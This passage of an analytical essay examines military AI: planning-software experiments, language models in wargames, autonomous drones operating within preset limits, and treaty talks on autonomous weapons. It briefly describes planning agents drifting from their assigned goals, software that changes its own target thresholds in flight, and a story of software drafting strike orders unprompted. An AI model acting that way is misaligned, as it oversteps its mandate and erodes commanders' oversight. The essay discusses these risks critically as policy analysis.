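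Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". It might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud that would block the weapon's view. The U.S. Air Force described the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements can be true, since people also make unworkable plans. But two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Officers could not check that many by hand, so they could easily miss a faulty plan.

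In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting warship, among other tasks. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

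Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that his team had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people had to remember it under time pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and text in advance so that its software could use them.

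The comparison also favours the software in other ways. It sets the best of several tools, at 97 percent, against the human planners in general, at 48 percent. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The organisers also simulated the effects of weather by hand, although cloud was Claude's example of what had gone wrong in DASH 2. When it announced the percentages, the Air Force did not explain who had judged the plans or whether the judges knew which came from software.

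Even so, these conditions are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 49 percentage points. DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at producing workable plans for an unfamiliar problem from clean data. Real headquarters often face unfamiliar problems under stress, but they rarely have clean data. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

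One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Her description suggests that a flawed draft may be valuable if an officer can repair it quickly, a benefit the percentages do not measure.

The Air Force has since tried using several tools together. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that an experiment in May 2026 appeared to speed up decisions, though analysts were still working on the data in July. Later that month, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in another DASH trial. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the workload data supported the idea that air and space crews face similar problems and that well-designed tools can free up some of their attention. Reducing the strain on crews is useful, but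 it does not by itself mean that their plans are better.

### Language models in the wargame room

Experiments at the US Army War College have been less encouraging. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game on 18 July 2025 about operations in the Pacific. One team used Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but after thirty minutes the players noticed that it required resources they did not have. One of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

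In an exercise on 1 July, army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the software's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can only extend patterns from its training data, whereas commanders must reason about unprecedented situations.

Instructors watching a class judged whether the plans were good, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It supports the modest conclusion that a plausible first draft can anchor a team's thinking, but it does not establish that language models cannot raise an unforeseen issue. One older model missed Taiwan, but so did the students, and an agent explicitly told to look for missing interests might have done better. The episode still gives some reason to doubt Liikola and Blomvall's expectation that agents will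 find what planners overlook.

### Machines that direct soldiers

A more basic objection is that software may end up directing soldiers if an army gives each job to the human or machine that does it best. Supporters of human-machine teams often compare them to a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, with a machine's head and a human body, because computers are advancing faster at analysis and planning than robots are at physical work such as clearing a ruined building.

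Jensen would reply that people remain in the loop and that agents only give the commander more options. Soldiers have also always carried out plans made by staff officers they never met. For a private ordered to cross a river, it may matter little whether a major or a program planned the crossing, provided that a responsible commander understood the plan and thought the crossing worth the risk.

That condition is the weak point in the reply. If software produces valid plans 97 percent of the time and a commander's own staff manage 48 percent, she will have to explain herself if something goes wrong after she overrules the software, but not if she agreed with it. This pressure to agree will grow as the software improves. Wilcox and Metcalf imagine a similar situation in a short story, in which software drafts strike orders unprompted and gives a tired officer sixty seconds to authorise them.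 She keeps the formal authority, but the software determines which decision she faces and how long she has to make it.

### Limits on planning agents

The simplest safeguard is for people to set the objective before an agent starts planning and to approve any later change to it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before consulting the software, which would make them less likely to fixate on its first answer. Braga and colleagues add a continuous check for "task drift", in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal. For example, an agent told to stop rocket fire should not end up planning to capture a town because launchers are repeatedly hidden there.

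Agents should also state their assumptions. If the road plan depends on the enemy having only four days of rockets, the commander needs to see that number, where it came from and how old it is. Braga and colleagues would require every recommendation to come with a justification that officers can trace to its sources. Gallitelli would have the software measure its own uncertainty and hand the matter to a person when that uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. This works only if the measurement is sound, because a wrong answer with low measured uncertainty will never trigger the handover.

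An independent reviewer should then look for flaws in the plan. Gallitelli proposes permanent teams of machine-learning specialists, experienced officers and electronic-warfare experts to attack the planning systems before and after armies start using them. Individual plans need the same testing. A second agent built on the same model is a poor reviewer because it may share the first one's mistakes, whereas a weather officer with her own forecast would catch the plan's use of an infrared weapon under cloud. Such a review might take two hours, which is little time to spend on a two-week campaign plan.

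Wilcox and Metcalf also want officers to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand the plan, and to work without it until they do. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect officers to take over when networks fail. Both requirements conflict with the promise of a much smaller staff. Six officers who normally supervise agents could not do the work of sixty when the agents stop, and after a few years without practice they might not remember how to plan on their own.

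## Machines act within limits set in advance

With planning agents, an officer still decides whether to strike. Some military leaders, officials and arms companies would let weapons find and attack targets without further human approval, within limits that a commander sets before launch. For example, the commander might allow a group of drones to attack rocket launchers in one valley for forty minutes.

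### Jamming, speed and numbers

Most small drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and jamming that link is one of the main defences against them. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Steckler (2026) argues that jammers would have much less effect on a drone that navigates without GPS and makes decisions on board. In *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, Harper (2026) reports General Caine's warning that US troops must expect autonomous systems to hunt them while the enemy jams their signals and tracks their movements.

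Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine are connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable keeps a person in control, although it limits the drone's range and can snag on trees. Jamming is therefore a stronger reason to use autonomy far behind enemy lines than near the front. It is also a stronger reason to let a drone steer itself to a target the pilot has chosen than to let it choose the target.

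Speed matters most in defence. A sea-skimming missile comes over a warship's horizon about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at three times that speed in 28. If twelve of the faster missiles arrive together, an officer who approves each shot has a little over two seconds per missile, and no change in procedure would make that workable.

On land, much of the delay comes from procedure rather than human reaction time. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders take longer to give clearance when the rules are more restrictive, so an army that finds an hour too long could shorten the procedure before it removes the person from the decision.

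The third problem is the number of drones. An opinion article, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), calls human-in-the-loop oversight of thousands of systems "a mathematical impossibility". That depends on how quickly requests for approval arrive. If a thousand drones each found one target over a ten-hour day, ten officers sharing the requests would have six minutes for each. They would have six seconds for each if the drones found all their targets within ten minutes.

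Individual approval is thus impossible in a mass attack, and possible but burdensome on a quieter day. Steering is a separate burden, which software can take over without choosing targets. The Pentagon is developing a program for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), it is meant to let one operator direct different makes of unmanned vehicle as a team.

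### The comparison with mission command

Supporters of preset limits point out that armies already delegate the use of force. Under mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander tells her subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. A general with a thousand soldiers does not approve each shot they fire, so perhaps she need not approve each drone strike.

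The comparison fails first because machines follow an order's wording rather than its purpose. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until Friday so that a supply convoy can cross. On Thursday a flood closes the road to the bridge, and the convoy heads for a ford upstream. A good captain moves his company to the ford, disobeying the wording of the order to carry out its purpose. Drones with orders to protect the bridge would stay there, even though the convoy no longer needed it.

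Better software could narrow this gap. A current language model, given the order and the flood report, would probably suggest the ford. But Steckler finds that reasoning models running on a drone decide far too slowly for battle. Even object-recognition models perform roughly 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than their laboratory versions do. A larger computer at headquarters could do the reasoning, but only while the link works, and drones need autonomy mainly when the link is down.

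A captain can refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as one to shell a working hospital. Programmers can put the hospital on a no-strike list, and the software may follow the list more reliably than a frightened soldier would. But somebody has to know about the hospital and add it. A commander who wants to attack the hospital can also simply delete the entry, whereas she would have to persuade or threaten the captain.

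Finally, a court can punish the captain, and he knows it, but it cannot punish a drone. Supporters can answer that nobody punishes an artillery shell either, because the law holds the people who fire it responsible. That reply is sound, but if the drones are weapons, supporters can no longer compare them to a subordinate, and the commander must answer for everything they do, including attacks she did not foresee. In this respect the drones are more like a minefield with a timer than a captain, and the limits must replace his judgment.

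### Seven limits

Suppose the commander in the valley sends out eight armed drones and can set seven limits on them. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, such weapons should finish their attacks within a time and area that match her intentions. If they can't, they should stop or ask for instructions.

The limit on *type of target* is meant to protect tractors, ambulances and people on foot. Steckler allows attacks only on truck-mounted launchers that the recognition software identifies with at least 90 percent confidence. This limit fails when the software misidentifies a target, and enemies will try to cause such errors. She mentions inflatable and plywood decoys in Ukraine, and US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Small drones may also waste their warheads on vehicles that are already destroyed.

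The *area* keeps the drones away from the town and from friendly positions. She draws a box six kilometres by four and cuts out a circle around every known farmhouse. But a drone can stay inside the box only if it can determine its position. Jamming can block GPS as well as the radio link. Navigation by camera works best for high-flying aircraft, which can compare the ground with satellite pictures, and it works poorly in low visibility. The jamming that justifies autonomy therefore also weakens this limit. If the drones may be 300 metres off course, a 200-metre circle around a farmhouse is too small.

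The *duration*, forty minutes from five o'clock, stops the drones from acting on information that is hours old. This is the most dependable limit because it needs only a clock, and if the clock fails, the drones still stop when their batteries run out. It does not protect against changes within the forty minutes.

She also caps the number of engagements at three, so that a mistake in the recognition software cannot lead to eight wrong strikes. The drones must share a count for this to work. If jamming cuts the links between them, each drone's software may still show strikes remaining after the group has used all three. She could assign the strikes to three particular drones beforehand, but then the other five could only search.

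The *weapon effect* restricts how far the harm spreads. A small warhead might destroy a truck and endanger people within twenty metres. This estimate covers only the warhead, and the danger can reach much further if the target is a launcher carrying a dozen rockets and those explode.

*Conditions for aborting* make a drone break off its attack if, for example, its camera shows a person or an unidentified vehicle within fifty metres. They cannot protect people the camera cannot see, such as a mechanic under a truck. They can also trigger too late, since a drone diving at forty metres a second covers eighty metres in its last two seconds. An enemy who learns of the rule could trigger it deliberately by placing mannequins beside each launcher.

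The last setting is *what the drones do when they lose contact*. The enemy can defeat them with a jammer if they return home, but nobody can recall them if they carry on. A compromise is to let them finish an attack on a target that a person has already approved but not begin a new one. The commander in the valley expects heavy jamming, so she lets them carry on until 5.40.

### Forty minutes in the valley

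The drones enter the valley at five o'clock and lose contact at 5.12. At 5.15 one of them films a launcher beside a barn, but the barn is inside an excluded circle, so the drone flies on. At 5.21 another finds a launcher in the quarry. The software rates its confidence in the match at 96 percent and the camera shows nobody nearby, so the drone attacks. At 5.33 a third drone finds a launcher on the western road, again with a high match and no one in view, and destroys it. The others fly home at 5.40, with two drones lost and two launchers destroyed.

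In a version of this case with one fact changed, the army's own infantry captures the launcher on the western road at 5.25. Headquarters learns of the capture at 5.26 and sends a recall order, but the jamming blocks it. At 5.33 two soldiers are driving the launcher back to their lines, and the drone's camera does not show them in the cab. The target is still a launcher inside the box, within the forty minutes and the limit of three strikes. The drone strikes it and kills both soldiers, although nothing has malfunctioned and the drone has stayed within every limit.

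A human pilot who had not heard about the capture might have made the same mistake. But a captain watching from a hillside might have wondered why an enemy launcher was driving towards his own army, and waited. None of the seven settings covers a launcher's direction of travel.

The commander could add a rule that spares launchers heading west, but then an enemy crew fleeing west would escape. The next surprise would probably be something else, such as a crew trying to surrender, and more rules help only with events that somebody has thought of.

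Tighter limits on time and area also reduce the risk from events nobody has thought of. Suppose such an event happens in the valley once every ten hours on average. The chance of one during a forty-minute mission is about 6 percent, and during a ten-minute mission it is less than 2 percent. But the shorter mission gives the drones only a quarter of the time to find the launchers.

### Weapons that choose and weapons that follow

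Navies have for decades let weapons fire by themselves within preset limits where the time and area are very small. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. It selects targets only from fast objects approaching the ship at close range, and sailors can turn it off. Some land-based air defences, including the Patriot missile system, also have automatic modes.

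These limits have failed too. During a 1996 exercise near Hawaii, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq.

Most "AI drones" in Ukraine have limited autonomy, usually terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone, picks a target on the screen and locks on. If jamming then cuts the link, the software keeps the drone pointed at that target for the rest of the flight. Some drones can also recognise and classify possible targets, but Steckler reports that every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew.

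The benefit appears to be large. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. He also reports that a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $300 per drone. If a drone without the module cost $700 and reached its target 15 percent of the time, an army would spend about $4,700 for each drone that got through. With the module and a 75 percent success rate, it would spend about $1,300.

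The figures measure arrival at the target, and the strikes remained imprecise. They cannot be used to judge how well software would choose targets, because a pilot had usually chosen them. However, they show that an army can solve much of its jamming problem without letting software make that choice.

So far, swarms have done little to change this. Some Ukrainian units use small groups of drones for which a person sets the target and software then determines which drone attacks first. Steckler considers the technology immature and itself vulnerable to jamming. He quotes the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who in January 2026 called the state of swarming "overstated".

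| System | Who picks the individual target | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The system, among fast objects approaching the ship | In service since 1980 |
| Harpy | The system, among radars that match its stored library | In service |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | The pilot, after which the software follows the target | Widespread |
| Switchblade loitering munition | The operator | In service |
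| Swarm Forge drones | Possibly the software, which officials want to complete whole missions | Trials |

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The US military wants to go further than Ukraine has. Its first large attempt was Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles and keep pace with China. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but experts quoted in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster computers and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles.

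By its deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who had worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was to blame. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. According to Defense One, it also failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones. Replicator therefore provides almost no evidence about whether preset limits work.

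In late 2025, the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, as it told The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the administration then requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times the $225.9 million of a year earlier. But only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a separate spending bill. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the group in its 2027 defence bill.

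Swarm Forge, one of the projects in Hegseth's January strategy, comes closer to letting machines choose. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that officials asked companies for at least four drones that could operate together in a June trial. Officials wanted to see "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions such as finding, fixing and finishing a target. They asked for "minimal operator intervention" but also for "meaningful human command", so a person would keep command but give up most of the control.

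Officials also asked for software that can adjust its confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. This could be useful if the light changes or the enemy repaints its trucks. But if the software can lower its own threshold from 90 to 70 percent, the commander no longer knows which limit is in force. Requiring an operator to make the change would be safer, but the operator could not do so if jamming had cut the link.

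Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies for the June event. At an earlier demonstration in Florida that January, a drone from a swarm blew up an inflatable tank. This was a reasonable test of whether the drone could hit something but a poor test of target recognition, since armies use inflatable tanks to fool enemy sensors.

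In a separate contest, the Pentagon has offered $100 million for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Officers could set limits faster by speaking, but they could also leave some out more easily. An officer who says "clear the valley" has given no end time, no maximum number of strikes and no rule about farmhouses, so the software would have to supply these limits or prompt the officer for them.

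Officials have meanwhile been placing these efforts under fewer leaders. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put all unmanned and autonomous programmes under one manager. Then, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities" and will both buy and operate drones. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

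A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. In a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act. They describe its mission as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. That mission does not include deciding what those systems may attack without approval.

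### What stands in the way

A new command would not remove most of the obstacles to autonomous drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles under technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His evidence is mostly interviews, case studies and his own service, so it cannot show how much each obstacle matters, but some of the cases are hard to dismiss.

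In one case, the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in winds that the Apache could handle, and some units left it behind when they deployed. But the Army continued the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly, he writes, for persisting with the pairing. An organisation that rewards people for reporting success will struggle to learn that its limits on a weapon don't work.

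Industry is another constraint. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons may not use Chinese components. One exception is SpektreWorks, a small company that won a $30 million contract in 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later.

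Large numbers of drones would also have to share the sky with helicopters and artillery shells. Human controllers now keep aircraft apart by following set procedures, which Steckler thinks are unsuited to airspace full of drones. The drones would have to share radio frequencies with friendly jammers too, and in Ukraine, units already jam their own side's drones by accident.

He expects a major war to remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not to quickly produce better onboard computers or a supply of batteries. In the meantime, the United States may have many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones, which have room for the necessary sensors and computing power. If so, the argument from numbers will be weakest for the large drones, which can best follow complicated limits.

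Steckler would keep some obstacles in place, including human authority over the use of force, and would strengthen testing, partly because soldiers will not use weapons they distrust. He writes that the rules of engagement autonomous systems would need do not yet exist, and that it is unclear whether such a system's actions could ever count as self-defence. A defence official told him about a warship captain fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024 who had an AI-based software update ready but put off installing it, unsure about using it in combat.

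## Binding rules on what machines may decide

Commanders who set their own limits on drones can loosen those limits when a war goes badly. Supporters of binding rules want to take some choices away from commanders, even if armies lose targets or battles as a result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants international law to ban machines that can take lives without human control, which he calls "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Fox News' *UN revisits killer robot regulations*. States have debated such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

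Supporters of binding rules argue that machines cannot make the judgments the law requires, that nobody may be answerable for a machine's errors, and that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. Better technology could weaken the first argument, but the dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Legal judgment in context

The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, but no programmer can list every form that surrender or injury might take. A soldier who wants to surrender may raise his hands, wave a shirt, or throw his rifle away and sit down, while a badly wounded one may do nothing at all. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking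 the law.

Proportionality is harder still, because the value of a target depends on the rest of the war. A rocket launcher matters more the night before a town is evacuated than the night before a ceasefire. A commander can weigh some of this before she launches a drone, but she has to guess who will be near the target.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. A drone does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it would not act out of revenge. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging property. A fair test would therefore compare the machine with a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint, and the machine might do better.

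The ICRC answers in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is weak evidence against Arkin, since people chose most of the targets in those wars, but it does suggest that careless commanders remain careless when given precise weapons. They could also switch off any restraints the programmers had built in. A flaw in how the software recognises surrender would affect every drone running it.

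Arkin's claim is about what machines could do one day. The argument from legal judgment is a good reason for a ban, but only until an army shows in realistic trials that its drones recognise surrendering and wounded people at least as well as its soldiers do.

### Answering for an error

Suppose a drone mistakes a minibus for a launcher and kills nine people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to blame anyone in such a case. The programmers warned that the software could make errors, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing the drone would be meaningless. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, which users cannot have without a working understanding of the system.

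Opponents can reply that the law already covers most of this. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing how it behaves may be reckless, and a court can punish her for that. The exception is a commander who tested the drones, set sensible limits and still killed nine people. No one has committed a crime in that case, but the same is true when a faulty fuse sends an artillery shell into a village.

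This reply shows that the gap is not new, though autonomous weapons could make it much larger. If machines carried out most strikes, no one would be to blame for a growing share of civilian deaths. States could respond by compensating victims automatically, which would not require a ban. Requiring human approval would not necessarily close the gap, because an officer with six seconds to approve a strike may be blamed for an error she had no chance to notice.

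### Killing by algorithm

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made the argument from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. If a machine kills a person because his outline matched a stored profile, nobody has considered whether he in particular should be killed, and he has nobody to plead with. On this view, the way the decision was made is wrong even if the machine chose a lawful target.

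Soldiers have seldom given the people they kill the consideration that Heyns describes. A gunner thirty kilometres away does not think about the individuals under his shells, and a soldier who sees his victim's face may kill him out of hatred. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the dignity of the people they spared would also matter.

Supporters of a ban can answer that somebody at least decided to shell a particular place at a particular time. But a commander who sends drones into one valley for forty minutes also chooses a place and a time, so the difference is one of degree. Much depends on whether one would accept more deaths to keep people making these decisions. People who would accept them have a reason to support a permanent ban, but others should want to see trial results first.

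Either way, the argument applies only to weapons that select people. It offers no objection to a Harpy diving on an unattended radar.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The ICRC and many states favour a two-part approach that reflects this difference. A treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would allow others but restrict the types of target they may attack and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. The ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

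The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It would also outlaw weapons whose target profile represents a person. Its reasons include the risk that such weapons might spread beyond the battlefield to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only when absolutely necessary, and to criminals or armed groups.

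The ICRC would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, use or intended purpose and, unlike a tank, can lose that status when these change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes it.

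Negotiators had dropped this restriction from the draft before the expert group's final session in August 2026, and the draft did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked for both the restriction and the ban but still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It particularly wanted to keep the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, the practical measures for human control, and the requirement for realistic testing.

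The table sets out the main proposals and their likely effects on the other three models.

| Proposed rule | AI prepares options | Agents do staff work | Machines act within preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Little effect | Little effect | Would probably exclude drones that change their own target types or confidence thresholds in flight |
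| No weapons that target people | Officers could still approve strikes on people whom software had found | Agents could still propose such strikes | Drones could attack launchers but not soldiers on foot |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Little effect | Plans could not assign an autonomous weapon to a farmhouse in use as a headquarters | Would exclude commandeered buses, bridges and houses |
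| Limits on area, duration and scale | Little effect | Plans would have to include the limits | Would turn a commander's choices into legal duties |
| Human judgment and control | Existing approval steps would probably suffice | Agents could not launch weapons without it | Depends on whether a decision at launch is enough |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation, with realistic testing | Applies if the software becomes part of an autonomous weapon | Same | Would delay or exclude weapons that armies cannot test adequately |

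The rules would barely affect software that only proposes targets. A draft definition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) covered "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that acts without an operator's intervention. That definition does not cover Maven and the artillery that receives its orders, as long as a person approves each strike.

An army could therefore let software find thousands of people, give officers a few seconds to approve each strike, and still comply with every rule on autonomous weapons in the table. This is a serious gap, because armed forces already use decision-support systems on a large scale, while weapons that select people by themselves remain rare.

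The rules would not prevent every accident with autonomous weapons either. In the valley example, the drone had stayed within its area and time limits, and the captured launcher was military by nature even though two friendly soldiers were inside.

### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980 with 128 member states. Its restrictions are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, and they have not adopted one since 2003.

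The ICRC points to an earlier success, the protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. But those lasers offered armies far less than autonomy does under heavy jamming. States can also abandon treaty commitments when they feel threatened. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russia.

The expert group spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements cover the definition, the application of existing law, human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability. The following week, according to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had secured deletions and last-minute changes. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Italy noted that people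 may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which can be interpreted broadly.

Seven countries then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted on 29 October for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained.

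The resolution that 163 states backed referred only to "an instrument", not to a binding treaty. Support had not broadened since 2023, when 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). But the later resolution did ask for negotiations.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of its last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday, he writes, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposed mandate in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which few of them could explain,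 and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., both were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The previous mandate (United Nations, 2025) was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Drafting the instrument itself is a small step forward, since any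 state can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

### The treaty majority and its opponents

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. In the September transcript, Austria argues that states need a treaty for legal clarity, because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. It also thinks another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

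The United States wants to keep talking within the CCW. Its delegate praised the agreed definition and the passages on human control, but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate proposed a multi-year mandate, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Jurist reports that at the Review Conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

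Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

China's position is more ambiguous. It was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution, and in September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, with a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 paper, however, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal weapons that operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that can be switched off.

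China, Russia, the United States, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine have also insisted on keeping "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A narrow reading of the word could exclude weapons designed to destroy equipment.

The opponents are right in their main legal argument that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but states disagree about what else the law requires. Turkey joined the September consensus only after stating for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. In the same United Nations transcript, it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria has a point about clarity if states can agree to the same words while interpreting them so differently.

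Opponents also fear losing useful technology. India warned against stigmatising it and noted that states face different security conditions. The two-part approach addresses much of this concern because it would still allow missile defences and anti-radar weapons. It would not satisfy an army that wants drones to attack infantry after jamming has cut the drones' links to their operators.

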